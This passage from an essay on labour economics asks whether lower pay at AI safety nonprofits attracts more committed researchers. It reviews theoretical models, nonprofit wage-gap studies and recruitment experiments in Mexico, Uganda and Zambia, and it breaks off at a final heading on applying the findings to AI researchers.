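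Nelson and Folbre also argued that, on Heyes's reasoning, the best way to get a devoted workforce would be to use only volunteers. This is a little unfair, since Heyes concludes that nurses should earn less than standard analysis would suggest, not as little as possible. But they are right that the reasoning fails at the extreme. As the salary approaches zero, the commitment a person without other income would need to accept the job grows without limit, so no amount is enough. Their argument that nurses may respond to better pay as a form of recognition is about how existing staff behave, so it doesn't affect Heyes's claim about applicants.

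Heyes also deliberately leaves out interviews and psychological tests, and says that employers can raise wages more easily when they can observe vocation. In the model, employers can also attract nurses with a vocation by letting them spend more of the day with patients and less on administration. Unlike a higher wage, this attracts only people who value the contact with patients. It also doesn't favor people with money. A safety nonprofit could similarly give researchers more time for the work most directly related to its mission, although that might also attract people who simply love research.

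### Unfilled jobs and able candidates

A low salary can also leave a job unfilled. In *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, Delfgaauw and Dur (2002) studied an employer who has one vacancy and can't observe how motivated applicants are. A lower wage raises the average motivation of those who apply but also makes it more likely that nobody suitable does. They object to Handy and Katz's case for low pay on the grounds that the most motivated worker in the economy may never see the advertisement. If the wage is so low that only this person would accept it, the employer can't hire someone slightly less motivated instead.

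This is a serious problem in a field with few qualified people. Suppose a nonprofit has ten finalists, drawn at random from the 1,000 researchers, and makes offers until one accepts. If their outside offers are $300,000, the nonprofit has a 99 percent chance of filling the job at a salary of $150,000 and a 61 percent chance at $110,000. If their outside offers are $600,000, the chance at a salary of $150,000 is about 16 percent.

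Delfgaauw and Dur also consider applicants who can credibly show how motivated they are. The employer can then promise a higher minimum wage without ending up with less motivated staff, because the promise gives applicants a reason to reveal their motivation.

Nelson and Folbre's remaining objection was that a vocation does not guarantee skill. Barigozzi and Raggi (2013), in *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation*, added skill to the model, as Nava Ashraf and colleagues later did in a related model of talent and prosociality. More skilled people have better outside offers, so a higher wage would normally attract more skilled but less motivated workers. If skill and motivation tend to go together, however, a higher wage can also attract people who are better on both counts or worse on both.

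Whether a raise brings in stronger or weaker candidates depends on how steeply outside pay rises with skill. If it rises slowly, skilled and motivated people will work for less than almost anyone else, so they are already on the staff and a raise attracts weaker candidates. If it rises steeply, their outside offers keep them away until the mission-driven employer pays more. AI companies pay their best researchers far more than average ones, which makes the second case more likely in AI safety, provided that able researchers also tend to be more committed. Barigozzi and Raggi found some evidence of such a link among workers in Italian nonprofits, who are very different from AI safety researchers.

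The threshold formula gives the same result in an example with two people who have no other income. One has a $600,000 outside offer and a commitment of 0.95, and the other has a $300,000 offer and a commitment of 0.75. Only the less committed person accepts a salary of $150,000, but both accept $240,000. The raise would also attract some people with little commitment, so its effect on average commitment depends on how many people there are of each kind.

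### Changing the assumptions

The logarithm is a convenient choice, and the effect of wealth depends on it. If every dollar were equally valuable, other income would make no difference, as in Heyes's model. If extra dollars lost their value faster than the logarithm implies, other income would matter more. With the logarithm, the threshold for a person with $150,000 of other income is about three fifths of the threshold for a person with none, but it is only a third with another standard formula, in which the value of income c is −1/c.

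Evidence from US graduates suggests that wealth affects which jobs people take. *Assets and Job Choice* (Luo and Mongey, 2019) compared students who attended the same college in different years and left with different amounts of debt because the college had changed its grants. It estimated that an extra $10,000 of student debt led graduates to take jobs paying $2,110 more a year. The extra debt also lowered their job satisfaction and made them less likely to work in low-paid public interest jobs such as teaching. These results are hard to explain if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. But the graduates were in their first jobs, and the effect may be smaller for an AI researcher with a $300,000 offer, who could repay $10,000 fairly quickly.

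The range of commitment from 0 to 1 is a guess, and its upper end may be too high. Luo and Mongey estimated that moving to a highly satisfying job was worth 6 percent of lifetime consumption on average, which corresponds to an m of about 0.06. Devotion to preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than ordinary job satisfaction, but the result is sensitive to how much more. If commitment among the 1,000 researchers ran only from 0 to 0.5, nobody without other income would accept $150,000, while 19 percent of those with other income would.

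In the example, commitment was also unrelated to wealth. But people with money may find it easier to develop a strong interest in a cause. Suppose all 200 better-off researchers have a commitment between 0.5 and 1, and the other 800 are as before. At $150,000, all 200 accept, and they make up 45 percent of those accepting. Average commitment is still 0.80, so a high proportion of wealthy staff would not mean that the staff lacked commitment.

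Wealth and commitment could also be negatively related. A researcher who has spent ten years at nonprofits may be very committed and have almost no savings, while one who has saved a lot may have chosen company work for the money. If the 200 better-off researchers had a commitment between 0 and 0.5, only 38 of them would accept $150,000. They would make up 20 percent of the pool but only 13 percent of those accepting. The critics are right that money makes a low salary easier to accept, but a low-paying organization doesn't necessarily end up with a wealthier staff.

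So far m has meant commitment alone, but enjoying the work and expecting a better company offer later both reduce the commitment a person needs to accept a lower salary. Suppose a researcher enjoys the nonprofit's technical problems enough to add 0.3 to the value of working there. Without other income, this person needs a commitment of only 0.39 to accept $150,000, slightly less than someone who has $150,000 of other income but doesn't especially enjoy the problems.

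The company job may also serve the mission. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, argues that motivated nurses mostly want to help people in need, which they could also do as social workers or school counselors. If those jobs satisfy that wish at least as well, motivated people will not accept lower pay to be nurses, and Heyes's result can reverse. The evidence for this view is mixed. In an Estonian survey that Fedele cites, nurses' top two reasons for working were that they enjoyed the job and had fun, and personal values came third.

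The argument may fit AI safety better than nursing, because Anthropic and OpenAI hire people to do alignment research. For a researcher choosing between one of those teams and a nonprofit, the relevant m is the difference in how much good they think each job would do. Someone who values the nonprofit's work at 0.9 and the company's at 0.5 has a difference of 0.4, and without other income would turn down a $150,000 salary at the nonprofit. Someone who values the nonprofit's work at 0.75 and thinks the company's safety research is worthless has a difference of 0.75 and would accept. In this case, the nonprofit would get the person who cares less about its work, because that person has a lower opinion of AI companies.

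## Checking whether a pay gap is a sacrifice by the worker

The threshold formula assumes we know each person's outside offer. Wage statistics almost never include those offers, so economists who study nonprofit pay have to compare nonprofit workers with other workers. Suppose a legal aid lawyer earns $75,000 and the average lawyer at a private firm earns $160,000. If the most any firm would have paid this lawyer is $90,000, the sacrifice is $15,000. The other $70,000 of the gap exists because the firms employ lawyers who can command higher pay.

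Economists have tried for about forty years to separate the pay cuts workers take from differences between the workers themselves. As their methods improved, they found that most of the average gap came from those differences, though lawyers and a few other groups seem to take a real pay cut.

### Comparing similar workers

Raw averages are nearly useless for checking whether workers sacrifice pay, because they don't compare people who could do each other's jobs. *Spotlight on Nonprofit Wages* (Newhouse and Abramson, 2026) used employers' records to show that US nonprofits paid an average of $1,315 a week in 2022, 97 percent of what companies paid. But hospitals and universities employ nearly 45 percent of nonprofit workers, some of them on high salaries. Without those two fields, the nonprofit average was $1,156, 14 percent less than at companies. The gap also varies by field. Nonprofit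 hospitals paid 17 percent more than for-profit ones, while nonprofits in social advocacy, probably the nearest category to AI policy work, paid 18 percent less than for-profit employers in that field. Weekly averages are also lower where more people work part-time.

Comparing similar workers in similar jobs can reverse the direction of a pay gap. *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (Macpherson, Hirsch and Even, 2024) used hourly pay from a large government survey of households. Nonprofit workers earned 5 to 13 percent more than company workers between 1994 and 2022, but they were older and better educated. Compared with company workers of similar education, experience, occupation, industry and location, they earned 4 to 7 percent less.

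That remaining gap could be a sacrifice, or it could reflect differences between workers with the same degree and job title that employers notice but surveys don't record. Macpherson and colleagues suggest that nonprofit workers may have built up fewer skills because they work about two hours less a week. They also report that 60 percent of nonprofit workers have health insurance through work, compared with 52 percent of company workers, so comparing wages alone may overstate what nonprofit workers give up.

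In an early test in 1983, the economist Burton Weisbrod compared the pay of public interest lawyers and lawyers in private practice, adjusting for experience, educational quality and academic performance. Ruhm and Borkoski report his estimate of the gap as 20 percent, while Hirsch and colleagues report it as about 25 percent. The public interest lawyers knew they earned less and expected this to continue, which suggests that they accepted lower pay knowingly, as a labor donation requires.

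Five years later John Goddeeris reanalyzed the same survey and came to the opposite conclusion. The gap was 37 percent with his definitions of the two groups, but he attributed all of it to the lawyers' own characteristics and found that the public interest lawyers would have earned no more in private practice. To reach this result he had to estimate what lawyers would have earned in jobs they did not hold, partly by using their political views and activities to predict which kind of law they would choose. This method works only if a lawyer's politics affect the choice of job but not what a private firm would pay, which is hard to verify.

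In 1996, Robert Frank noted that prominent New York law firms were paying new lawyers $80,000, while the American Civil Liberties Union was paying $25,000. These salaries don't show how many of the ACLU's recruits could have gotten the $80,000 jobs. Frank's main evidence came from recent Cornell graduates in many occupations. Those at nonprofits earned 59 percent less than company employees of the same sex with similar grades and courses, but the sample was small and unrepresentative.

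Larger studies had trouble identifying nonprofit workers. Preston's 1989 study estimated a 15 percent gap for white-collar workers, but its survey data did not record whether an employer was a nonprofit, so Preston counted everyone in industries where nonprofits employed at least two thirds of private workers. The 1990 census did record this, and Laura Leete used it in 2001 to show that the average gap was close to zero among people in the same detailed industry and occupation, though it ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative in individual industries. Ruhm and Borkoski found that an 11 percent gap disappeared after they controlled for just seven industry categories.

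However, adjusting for industry may remove some of the sacrifice along with the differences between workers. Ruhm and Borkoski point out that a whole industry may pay badly, at nonprofit and for-profit employers alike, because people like what it does. Somebody who leaves banking to run a hospice has given up a lot of money, but comparing pay at nonprofit and for-profit hospices would not show that loss.

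### Following the same person

A better approach is to follow people who move between companies and nonprofits. People keep most of their skills when they change jobs, so if a lawyer earns 20 percent less after joining a charity, lower skill is a much less likely explanation.

Ruhm and Borkoski compared the pay of people who answered the government survey twice, a year apart. Weekly pay rose by about 4 percent when people left nonprofits for companies and fell by about 2 percent when they went the other way. Hirsch and colleagues later repeated the comparison with data from 1996 to 2015 and found that the average change was "a precisely estimated zero". Men at nonprofits earned 11 percent less than similar men at companies in 2011–15, but men who switched lost only about 1 percent. Most of the men's gap therefore seems to come from differences in skill or experience that the usual adjustments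 miss.

However, people who switch jobs may not be typical of everyone who gets an offer. Suppose ten company lawyers each get an offer from a charity, five at 5 percent below their current pay and five at 40 percent below. If only the first five accept, the survey will show a 5 percent loss, although the average offer was 22.5 percent below current pay. Ruhm and Borkoski warn that people mostly change jobs when they gain from it, so moves into the lower-paying sector understate the gap. This may be why they found a smaller change for people joining nonprofits than for people leaving them, although the difference was not statistically significant.

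A pay gap can also overstate the worker's sacrifice. An exhausted company manager might join a charity for a smaller job with shorter hours. The pay cut would look like a sacrifice for the charity even if the manager would have accepted the same cut at a quieter company.

Ruhm and Borkoski also looked at people who had lost their jobs through closures and layoffs, and so had not chosen to leave. They found little sign of a nonprofit pay cut in this group. But few nonprofit workers had lost jobs, and only 3 percent of those laid off by companies had moved to nonprofits, so these estimates are very imprecise.

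### The Florida tax records

Johnston and Johnston had far better data, from the reports of each worker's earnings that Florida employers file with the state every quarter. The records for 2003 to 2012 cover nearly all employees and include the employer's legal status, which workers often get wrong. Nonprofits employed 72 percent of Florida's hospital workers in 2010, but in a census survey only 43 percent of hospital workers said they worked for one. Workers who don't know that their employer is a nonprofit can hardly have accepted lower pay for that reason.

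Johnston and Johnston used an event study, which lines up many people's records around the same event, in this case the quarter in which each person started a new job. They kept people who had spent at least a year and a half in both the old job and the new one, which left 92,429 moves from companies to nonprofits and 66,928 from nonprofits to companies. They tracked earnings from six quarters before each move to twelve quarters after it, and compared people who left a company for a nonprofit with people who left one company for another. They needed this comparison because changing jobs itself affects recorded pay. For example, earnings appear to drop by nearly 20 percent in the first quarter of a new job because most people start partway through the quarter.

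In simplified form, their model is

log earnings = person + calendar quarter + time since the move + ρ × nonprofit

The "person" term is a separate constant for each worker and accounts for everything about them that doesn't change. The last term applies only while someone works at a nonprofit, so ρ measures how much the same person's pay differs there.

Adding the person term reduced the pay gap between nonprofit and company workers from 5.5 percent to about 1 percent, with nonprofit workers still earning less. Johnston and Johnston therefore attribute 80 percent of the gap to differences between the workers and 20 percent to nonprofits paying the same worker less. The share attributed to differences between workers stayed between 74 and 83 percent when they varied the other adjustments.

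The pay gap varies widely between fields, which the average doesn't show. A minus sign in this table means nonprofits pay less. The figures are differences in log earnings, so reading them as percentages slightly overstates the larger losses.

| Field | Different workers compared | Same worker |
|---|---|---|
| Legal aid | −26% | −13% |
| Religious organizations | −26% | −10% |
| Civic organizations | −8% | −5% |
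| Social advocacy | −24% | −2% |
| Grantmaking | −12% | −2% |
| Hospitals | +1% | 0% |
| Outpatient care | +7% | +4% |
| Child care | +5% | +5% |

Weisbrod and Goddeeris may both have been partly right about lawyers, since about half of the legal aid pay gap remains when the same person's pay is compared inside and outside legal aid. Advocacy workers also earn far less than the company workers in Johnston and Johnston's comparison, but someone who moves into advocacy takes a pay cut of only about 2 percent. Few companies do advocacy, so the comparison group came from the industries that exchanged the most workers with it, which weakens the comparison.

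Johnston and Johnston could not explain why the fields differ so much. Neither employers' competition for staff nor how long people stayed in their jobs accounted for it. The theory that pay depends on the marginal worker predicts a bigger pay cut where nonprofits have few jobs to fill. Hirsch and colleagues cite a study by Daniel Jones that found this pattern in census data, but Johnston and Johnston found no sign of it in Florida.

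### What "who the workers are" can mean

The person term includes skill and any other lasting trait that affects pay, such as reluctance to bargain or a preference for calm workplaces that leads someone to lower-paid company jobs as well. The 80 percent therefore doesn't prove that nonprofit workers are less able.

The part of pay that the model attributes to a worker's fixed traits can also include the effect of earlier sacrifices. Suppose a law student trains in asylum law when tax law would have paid twice as much. If the student later moves from a small private asylum practice to a charity at the same salary, the event study shows no loss, because the student gave up the higher pay before starting the first job.

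The remaining 1 percent isn't necessarily a sacrifice either, because the tax records don't include hours, benefits or how demanding a job is. Ruhm and Borkoski estimated that people who switched to nonprofits worked about 0.2 fewer hours a week, roughly half a percent of a full-time week. If the Florida workers did the same, shorter hours would account for about half of their average pay cut.

The 80–20 split also depends heavily on the state of the economy. In 2005, before the recession, the overall gap in Florida was 8 percent and the same worker earned 6.5 percent less at a nonprofit than at a company, so about four fifths of the gap was a pay cut. By 2008 the pay cut had disappeared, and from 2009 to 2012 the same worker earned 2 to 3 percent more at a nonprofit. The headline result is an average across a boom and a severe recession. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern nationally,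 with nonprofit workers furthest behind when company wages had been rising quickly.

High earners lost more than average. At the 95th percentile of earnings, the same person earned 10 percent less at a nonprofit, while people near the bottom earned about 3 percent more. Johnston and Johnston suggest that senior staff accept influence over what the organization does as part of their reward. They also mention that US tax law penalizes nonprofits and their managers for "unreasonable" pay, so boards may set salaries cautiously. In that case the lower salary is not a donation by the manager, although a manager who could earn more elsewhere still has to accept it.

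Newcomers to religious, civic and advocacy organizations gradually narrowed the pay gap with people who had moved between companies, and Johnston and Johnston projected that the gap would close early in the fourth year after the move. Lawyers did not catch up during the three years after their move.

### Paying to do research

Even a confirmed pay cut may reflect love of the work rather than commitment to the mission. The best-known evidence that scientists accept less money to do research is Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), a study of biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had several job offers. The employers differed in how much they let scientists pursue and publish their own research. Stern compared the offers each person received and found that jobs with more of this freedom paid less. The result also held when he left out academic jobs.

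It held only when he compared offers to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist has offers of $100,000 from a company that keeps its research secret and $90,000 from one that publishes, while a weaker biologist has a single offer of $70,000 from another secretive company. The strong biologist would have to give up $10,000 to work at the company that publishes. But comparing offers across both biologists makes openness seem to raise pay, because the publishing company's offer is higher than the $85,000 average of the other two.

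Stern's method avoids some of the problems with studying job changers because it compares offers a person receives at about the same point in their career, including the ones they turn down. But it measures how much less the more scientific jobs pay, not how much pay a particular scientist would give up to have one. Someone who loves research may have to accept only a small pay cut, even if they would have accepted a larger one, while someone indifferent to research can take the higher offer.

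Pay may also differ between employers because a researcher's experience suits some jobs better than others. Diethorn and Marschke (2022) found that biomedical PhDs earn persistently less when the tasks in their current job do not match those in their previous one. Postdoctoral training raised later salaries when the match was good and lowered them when it was poor, as it often was in industry. The study did not test Stern's result and probably doesn't explain it. Postdoctoral experience should fit a research-oriented employer better than a commercial one, so a mismatch would tend to lower the commercial offer, the reverse of what Stern observed.

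A small pay gap could easily mislead a safety nonprofit. Someone who has spent five years on research that companies don't use may get only a modest company offer, and so seem to give up little by staying. They may have made their real sacrifice earlier, when they chose to specialize in that research.

### Alignment researchers

These percentages don't apply directly to AI safety. The national figures mostly describe nurses, teachers, clergy and office staff, and the Florida records end in 2012. Legal aid lawyers are probably the nearest comparison, because companies also pay well for skills like theirs. Even so, it would be risky to assume that half of any gap in AI safety is a pay cut. If a nonprofit's researchers earn $150,000 less than the average company researcher, half of that gap is $75,000. This could be the average of one researcher who turned down a company offer paying $150,000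 more and another who could not have got a better offer anywhere.

The pay cut may be larger than in the Florida data because AI researchers are high earners and companies are competing hard for them, which makes 2005 a better guide than 2010. But the best-funded safety nonprofits have already closed most of the salary gap.

Stern's approach is easier to use in AI safety than the Florida one, because strong candidates often have several offers at once. Suppose a researcher has three offers. A company offers $350,000 but would choose the research questions and keep the results private. A research institute with no interest in AI risk offers $220,000 and the freedom to choose questions and publish results. The safety nonprofit offers $200,000 and the same freedom. If the jobs are otherwise alike, choosing the nonprofit over the institute shows that the researcher values the mission at $20,000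 a year or more. Choosing it over the company shows only that the mission and the freedom are together worth at least $150,000 a year to the researcher. A director who knows about the company's offer but not the institute's could easily attribute the whole $150,000 to the mission.

Pay records would be harder to interpret for people who move from AI companies to nonprofits mid-career. An event study would correctly measure the pay cut of an engineer who leaves Anthropic with several million dollars in vested shares and joins a nonprofit at half the salary. It would omit an equally committed colleague who wanted to make the same move but, without savings, could not afford to.

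## Checking whether lower pay attracts more committed applicants

Pay records show what people earned in the jobs they took, but not who would have applied at a different salary. An employer can find that out by advertising the same job in several places, randomly assigning a salary to each place, and comparing the applicants. Economists have run experiments of roughly this kind in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia. In Mexico, a higher wage attracted more capable applicants who seemed no less motivated. In Uganda, the prospect of higher earnings discouraged some of the most motivated candidates. The Zambian experiment advertised career prospects instead of higher pay, and the people hired were more capable and just as devoted to their communities.

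### A higher wage in Mexico

In 2011 Mexico's federal government recruited 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Their job was to find out which public services people lacked and help get them provided. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment in this recruitment drive. The government advertised the job at colleges in 106 towns, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 of them and 3,750 in the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and motivation.

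The higher wage attracted more capable applicants. Their previous jobs had paid about 820 pesos a month more than those of applicants offered the lower wage, and they scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning. They were also more conscientious and more emotionally stable. Towns with the higher wage had 26 percent more applicants on average, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

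As part of the exam, applicants rated how far they agreed with 40 statements about politics, public service and helping others, a standard questionnaire for measuring public service motivation in research on government work. Applicants at the higher wage scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher, so on this measure the extra pay did not lower applicants' average motivation and may have raised it.

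Applicants' accounts of what they had done are less reassuring. At the lower wage, about 60 percent said they had done charity work in the past year. At the higher wage the share was about 10 percentage points lower, and the evidence for this drop is statistically stronger than the evidence for the rise in the questionnaire score. Volunteering was about the same in both groups, and so was the amount applicants said they would give a stranger in a hypothetical game. Dal Bó and colleagues call these results mixed and conclude that they found no evidence of a loss of motivation. That is fair, but it doesn't show that there was no loss. The drop in charity work may also reflect less free time rather than less motivation, since applicants at the higher wage were more likely to have held a job.

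The government then offered jobs at random to applicants who had reached a minimum score on the reasoning test. Its first offers filled 43 percent of places at the lower wage and 58 percent at the higher one. Most of the difference came from candidates recruiters could not reach a few weeks after the exam, rather than from refusals. Higher pay made the most difference for posts far from home. Among candidates recruiters did reach, about 25 percent accepted a post more than 200 kilometers away at the lower wage and about 80 percent at the higher wage.

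Applicants' motivation scores did not predict whether they took the job. If lower pay selects for commitment at the offer stage, more motivated applicants should have been more likely to accept. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but it does not support the claim.

Dal Bó and colleagues explain how a raise can attract people who are both more able and more motivated, using much the same reasoning as Barigozzi and Raggi. More able people tend to be more motivated, but as ability increases, outside pay (what people could earn elsewhere) rises faster than motivation. If motivation were unrelated to outside pay, a raise would lower applicants' average motivation, as the defenders of low pay expect.

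### Higher expected earnings in Uganda

BRAC, one of the world's largest nonprofits, recruits women in Ugandan villages as health promoters. A promoter visits her neighbors, teaches them about health and checks on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC doesn't pay her for this, but she earns money by selling soap, salt, cooking oil and simple medicines at a small profit.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno 2019) tested what people infer from the pay for an unfamiliar job. In 2012, BRAC was expanding into villages where it had never worked. It recruited in 315 villages with leaflets that were identical except for one true statement about what existing promoters earned. Depending on the village, the leaflet gave monthly earnings as up to 200,000 shillings, an average of 30,000, or at least 7,000. The actual terms were the same everywhere, but women who saw a higher figure expected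 to earn more.

Higher expected earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants but also changed who applied. *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015) includes an earlier version of the study, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones. In that version, women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when the leaflet gave the highest earnings figure as when it gave the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36 percent less likely to apply.

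BRAC told its recruiters to favor candidates who cared about the effect on the community, but the recruiters could choose only among women who had applied. The promoters hired with the highest pay figure gave 55 percent less when researchers invited them to donate privately to a health charity, and they were 32 percent less likely to have volunteered.

To find out why, Deserranno showed the same leaflets to about 6,800 women in 231 other villages and asked what they thought of the job. She ran this as a separate experiment because the questions might have changed who applied. Women who saw the highest figure were 17 percent more likely than those who saw the lowest to think that people became promoters to make money and not to improve health. They also thought promoters spent more of their time selling, but they did not expect longer hours or harder work.

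In Heyes's model of nurses, everyone who would apply at a lower wage still applies at a higher one. In Uganda, however, some motivated women did not apply because they thought a well-paid promoter would do less good. Higher pay lowered the commitment threshold for accepting the job, but it also reduced how much these women valued the work.

The leaflets also seem to have affected who stayed. Over two years 27 percent of promoters dropped out, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher among those who had seen the highest pay figure than among those who had seen the lowest. Some of them probably quit out of disappointment. A woman who had read "up to 200,000" and then earned 30,000 had good reason to leave, however much she cared about her neighbors' health. An employer who pays the salary it advertises would not cause the same disappointment. When Deserranno controlled for how much the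 promoters wanted to help others, the gap shrank by 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

In the published version, the more prosocial promoters were 13 percentage points more likely to stay and performed 17 percent better. Deserranno adds in *Does higher pay attract better applicants?* that promoters who answered the low-paying advertisement visited more households and were more likely to visit the most vulnerable ones. Households in their areas were also more likely to know how to treat diarrhea.

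### Career prospects in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil service job for health workers in remote villages, where religious groups and other charities had relied largely on volunteers. Officials worried that offering a career would attract ambitious people who cared less about the villages. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020) by randomly assigning 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One read, "Want to serve your community?" The other advertised the chance to gain skills and boost one's career, and listed nurse and clinical officer among the jobs that health workers might move on to.

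The experiment did not vary wages. Neither poster mentioned pay, and the job paid $290 a month in every district. Promotion could eventually bring more money, since newly qualified nurses earned $530, but it could also let someone help more patients, which might attract committed people too. The career poster also left out the appeal to serve the community. A difference between the two groups of applicants could therefore come from the career message, the missing appeal or both.

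The career poster attracted applicants with better school exam results. They also scored lower on prosociality, averaging 2.34 compared with 2.51, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the career poster attracted less devoted applicants is therefore weak.

Local panels interviewed nearly five candidates for each job and mostly picked those with strong exam results. The people they chose scored 2.55 on prosociality whichever poster they had seen, and those who had seen the career poster still had better exam results. Ashraf and colleagues calculated that if the panels had chosen at random, the typical prosociality scores would have been 2.46 with the career poster and 2.54 with the community poster. Careful selection removed this gap, which would have been only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

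All the new health workers then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. The researchers did this so that any later difference in their work would come from who they were, not from what they hoped to gain. To check that this had worked, they gave each worker 50 beans to divide among cards that listed the benefits of the job. Before training, those who had seen the career poster put more beans on a good future career. When the researchers repeated the exercise nearly two years later, the difference had disappeared.

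Over 18 months, health workers in the community group made 319 household visits each, and those in the career group made about 94 more, an increase of 29 percent. The career group's visits lasted just as long, and its members were no more likely to quit. Health workers reported their own visits by text message, so they could have exaggerated, but clinic records and a survey of households broadly supported their reports. In the career group's districts, 30 percent more women gave birth at a health center.

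The share of young children who were underweight was also 25 percent lower in the career districts, a drop of about 5 percentage points from 21 percent. This is the most striking result but one of the less certain, because if there were no effect, a gap this large would still appear by chance 6 to 11 percent of the time, depending on the method.

Differences in measured traits explained only 44 percent of the gap in visits. The career poster seems to have attracted people who were better at the job in ways that exam results and questionnaires did not measure.

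### Why the ablest applicants may also be committed

Ashraf and colleagues explain these results with a model of who applies. Each person has an ability, a, of at least 0 and a prosociality, s, between 0 and 1. The job comes with a material reward, M, which includes the value of future promotion. In a simple version of their example, a health worker's effort, e, produces health worth 2e + a but makes the job worth e² less to the worker. The worker values that health at s times its worth, so they choose e = s, and the job is worth s² + as + M to them.

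Suppose the person's best alternative is worth a² + a. If we ignore the trouble of applying and the risk of rejection, they apply when

s² + as + M > a² + a

Higher ability raises the value of both options, but it raises the value of the alternative more. So at each level of prosociality, people above a certain level of ability don't apply.

| Prosociality | Ability limit when M is 1 | Ability limit when M is 2 |
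|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

Someone with an ability of 1.2 applies for a reward of 1 only if their prosociality is above 0.81, but applies for a reward of 2 if it is above 0.40. The argument for low pay holds at this ability, since a higher reward also attracts equally able people who care less. But someone with an ability of 1.6 never applies for a reward of 1, and applies for a reward of 2 only if their prosociality is above 0.87. An employer who can spot the ablest applicants will therefore hire very prosocial people at either reward, and abler ones at the higher reward.

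The Zambian data roughly fit this pattern. The strongest candidates were about equally prosocial whichever poster they had seen, while weaker candidates who had seen the career poster were less prosocial than those who had seen the other one. But the estimates for each level of ability are too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

The model only partly supports higher pay, because it still relies on a pay gap to select for commitment. Its able applicants are prosocial because other able people would take the better-paid jobs available to them. If a safety nonprofit matched AI companies' pay at every level of ability, its strongest applicants would no longer need to be committed. The model supports a raise that is enough to attract excellent people but still leaves them earning less than they could elsewhere.

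It also leaves out other income, which makes ability weaker evidence of commitment in people who are already rich.

### Why the results differ

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Monthly wage | Earnings figure on a leaflet | Career or community poster |
| Employer | Federal government | Nonprofit new to the area | National government |
| How it chose people | At random above a test cutoff | One woman from each village's applicants | Panel picked the two best |
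| Evidence of commitment | Questionnaire, reported charity work, hypothetical games | Donations, past volunteering | Plans to stay, closeness to the community |
| Information on money | Previous pay | Income | Occupation |

Deserranno argues that higher pay put off motivated candidates in Uganda because neither the employer nor the job was familiar. In Mexico and Zambia, applicants knew the government and were applying for an ordinary salaried job, so they could infer little about the job's purpose from better terms. It probably also mattered that the promoters in Uganda earned all their income from sales, so it was reasonable to think that someone earning 200,000 shillings a month spent a lot of time selling.

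A well-known safety nonprofit that pays its staff from grants should have less of this problem, because candidates can read its research and judge its purpose. A new organization that AI companies pay to test their models is closer to the Ugandan case. If it advertises a $500,000 salary, committed candidates may question its independence. Explaining in the advertisement where the money comes from might help, though none of these experiments tested that.

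How employers choose among applicants also matters, but they can't select committed people who never apply. In Zambia, the candidates the panels wanted had applied, and the panels identified them. In Uganda, many of the women with volunteering experience never applied, and BRAC was choosing one promoter from a group of about fifteen women, so no interview could have made up for their absence. A director who raises salaries should therefore check whether committed people are still applying, not just whether the average applicant seems less committed.

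Some of the disagreement may also come from the measures. Someone who wants a job has a reason to agree that public service is noble. A better-paid job gives applicants more reason to exaggerate, which could bias the Mexican comparison. But the exam required applicants to sign an honor code, and nobody told them whether their answers would count. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign of manipulation in how the answers fitted together. The lower rate of charity work among applicants at the higher wage also suggests that they were not giving the most flattering answer to every question.

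The Zambian measure combined applicants' answers to two questions: whether they expected to be living in the community in five to ten years, and which picture they chose from a set showing two circles, labeled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. Someone who hoped to train as a doctor in the capital could score low while caring just as much about patients. The career poster was designed to attract such people, so this measure may exaggerate how much less prosocial its applicants were.

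Donations and past volunteering are harder to fake, but giving away money supplied by a researcher may reveal little about willingness to give up part of a salary. *Charitable Dictators?* (2017) reports an experiment in which Ugandan students, civil servants and private sector workers divided a sum of money between themselves and a local charity. About 30 percent gave all of it away, but very few added any of their own money when asked.

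Still, Deserranno's measures did predict how people behaved on the job. Promoters who gave one standard deviation more were about 6 percentage points less likely to drop out, and those with volunteering experience were 13 points less likely. This makes them more convincing than a questionnaire score alone. If a safety organization used past volunteering in the same way, it could partly be measuring wealth, because unpaid work is easier for people who don't need the money.

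### Asking for less from a better employer

Other experiments keep the job the same and change what workers know about the employer. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces. According to Columbia Business School, where Burbano works, these were Elance, which freelance programmers and designers used, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which offers small tasks for small payments. Burbano told some workers, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility, then asked workers for the lowest pay they would accept.

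In one experiment, learning about the employer's social responsibility lowered workers' average pay request only slightly, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the other, workers who learned about it asked for 44 percent less. These results make it more plausible that able people will accept lower pay from an employer they approve of.

However, workers may ask for less pay out of self-interest rather than commitment to a cause. Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested workers prefer a responsible employer, because they expect a company that treats the community well to treat its staff well too. A freelancer who has had clients fail to pay might accept a lower price from one who seems honest. Similarly, a researcher might choose a nonprofit over an AI company because they expect kinder managers or less pressure.

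Burbano (2019) studied effort instead of pay in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*. A message about the employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially if they were prosocial. So commitment seems to explain some, but not all, of the response to an employer that does good.

The amounts were also small compared with a salary. Accepting 44 percent less for several years might affect where someone can live, unlike accepting 44 percent less for a short online job. And workers asked for less pay because they learned something good about the employer, not because the employer offered less. A safety nonprofit could advertise its mission just as clearly with a $350,000 salary as with a $200,000 one.

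### Applying this to AI researchers

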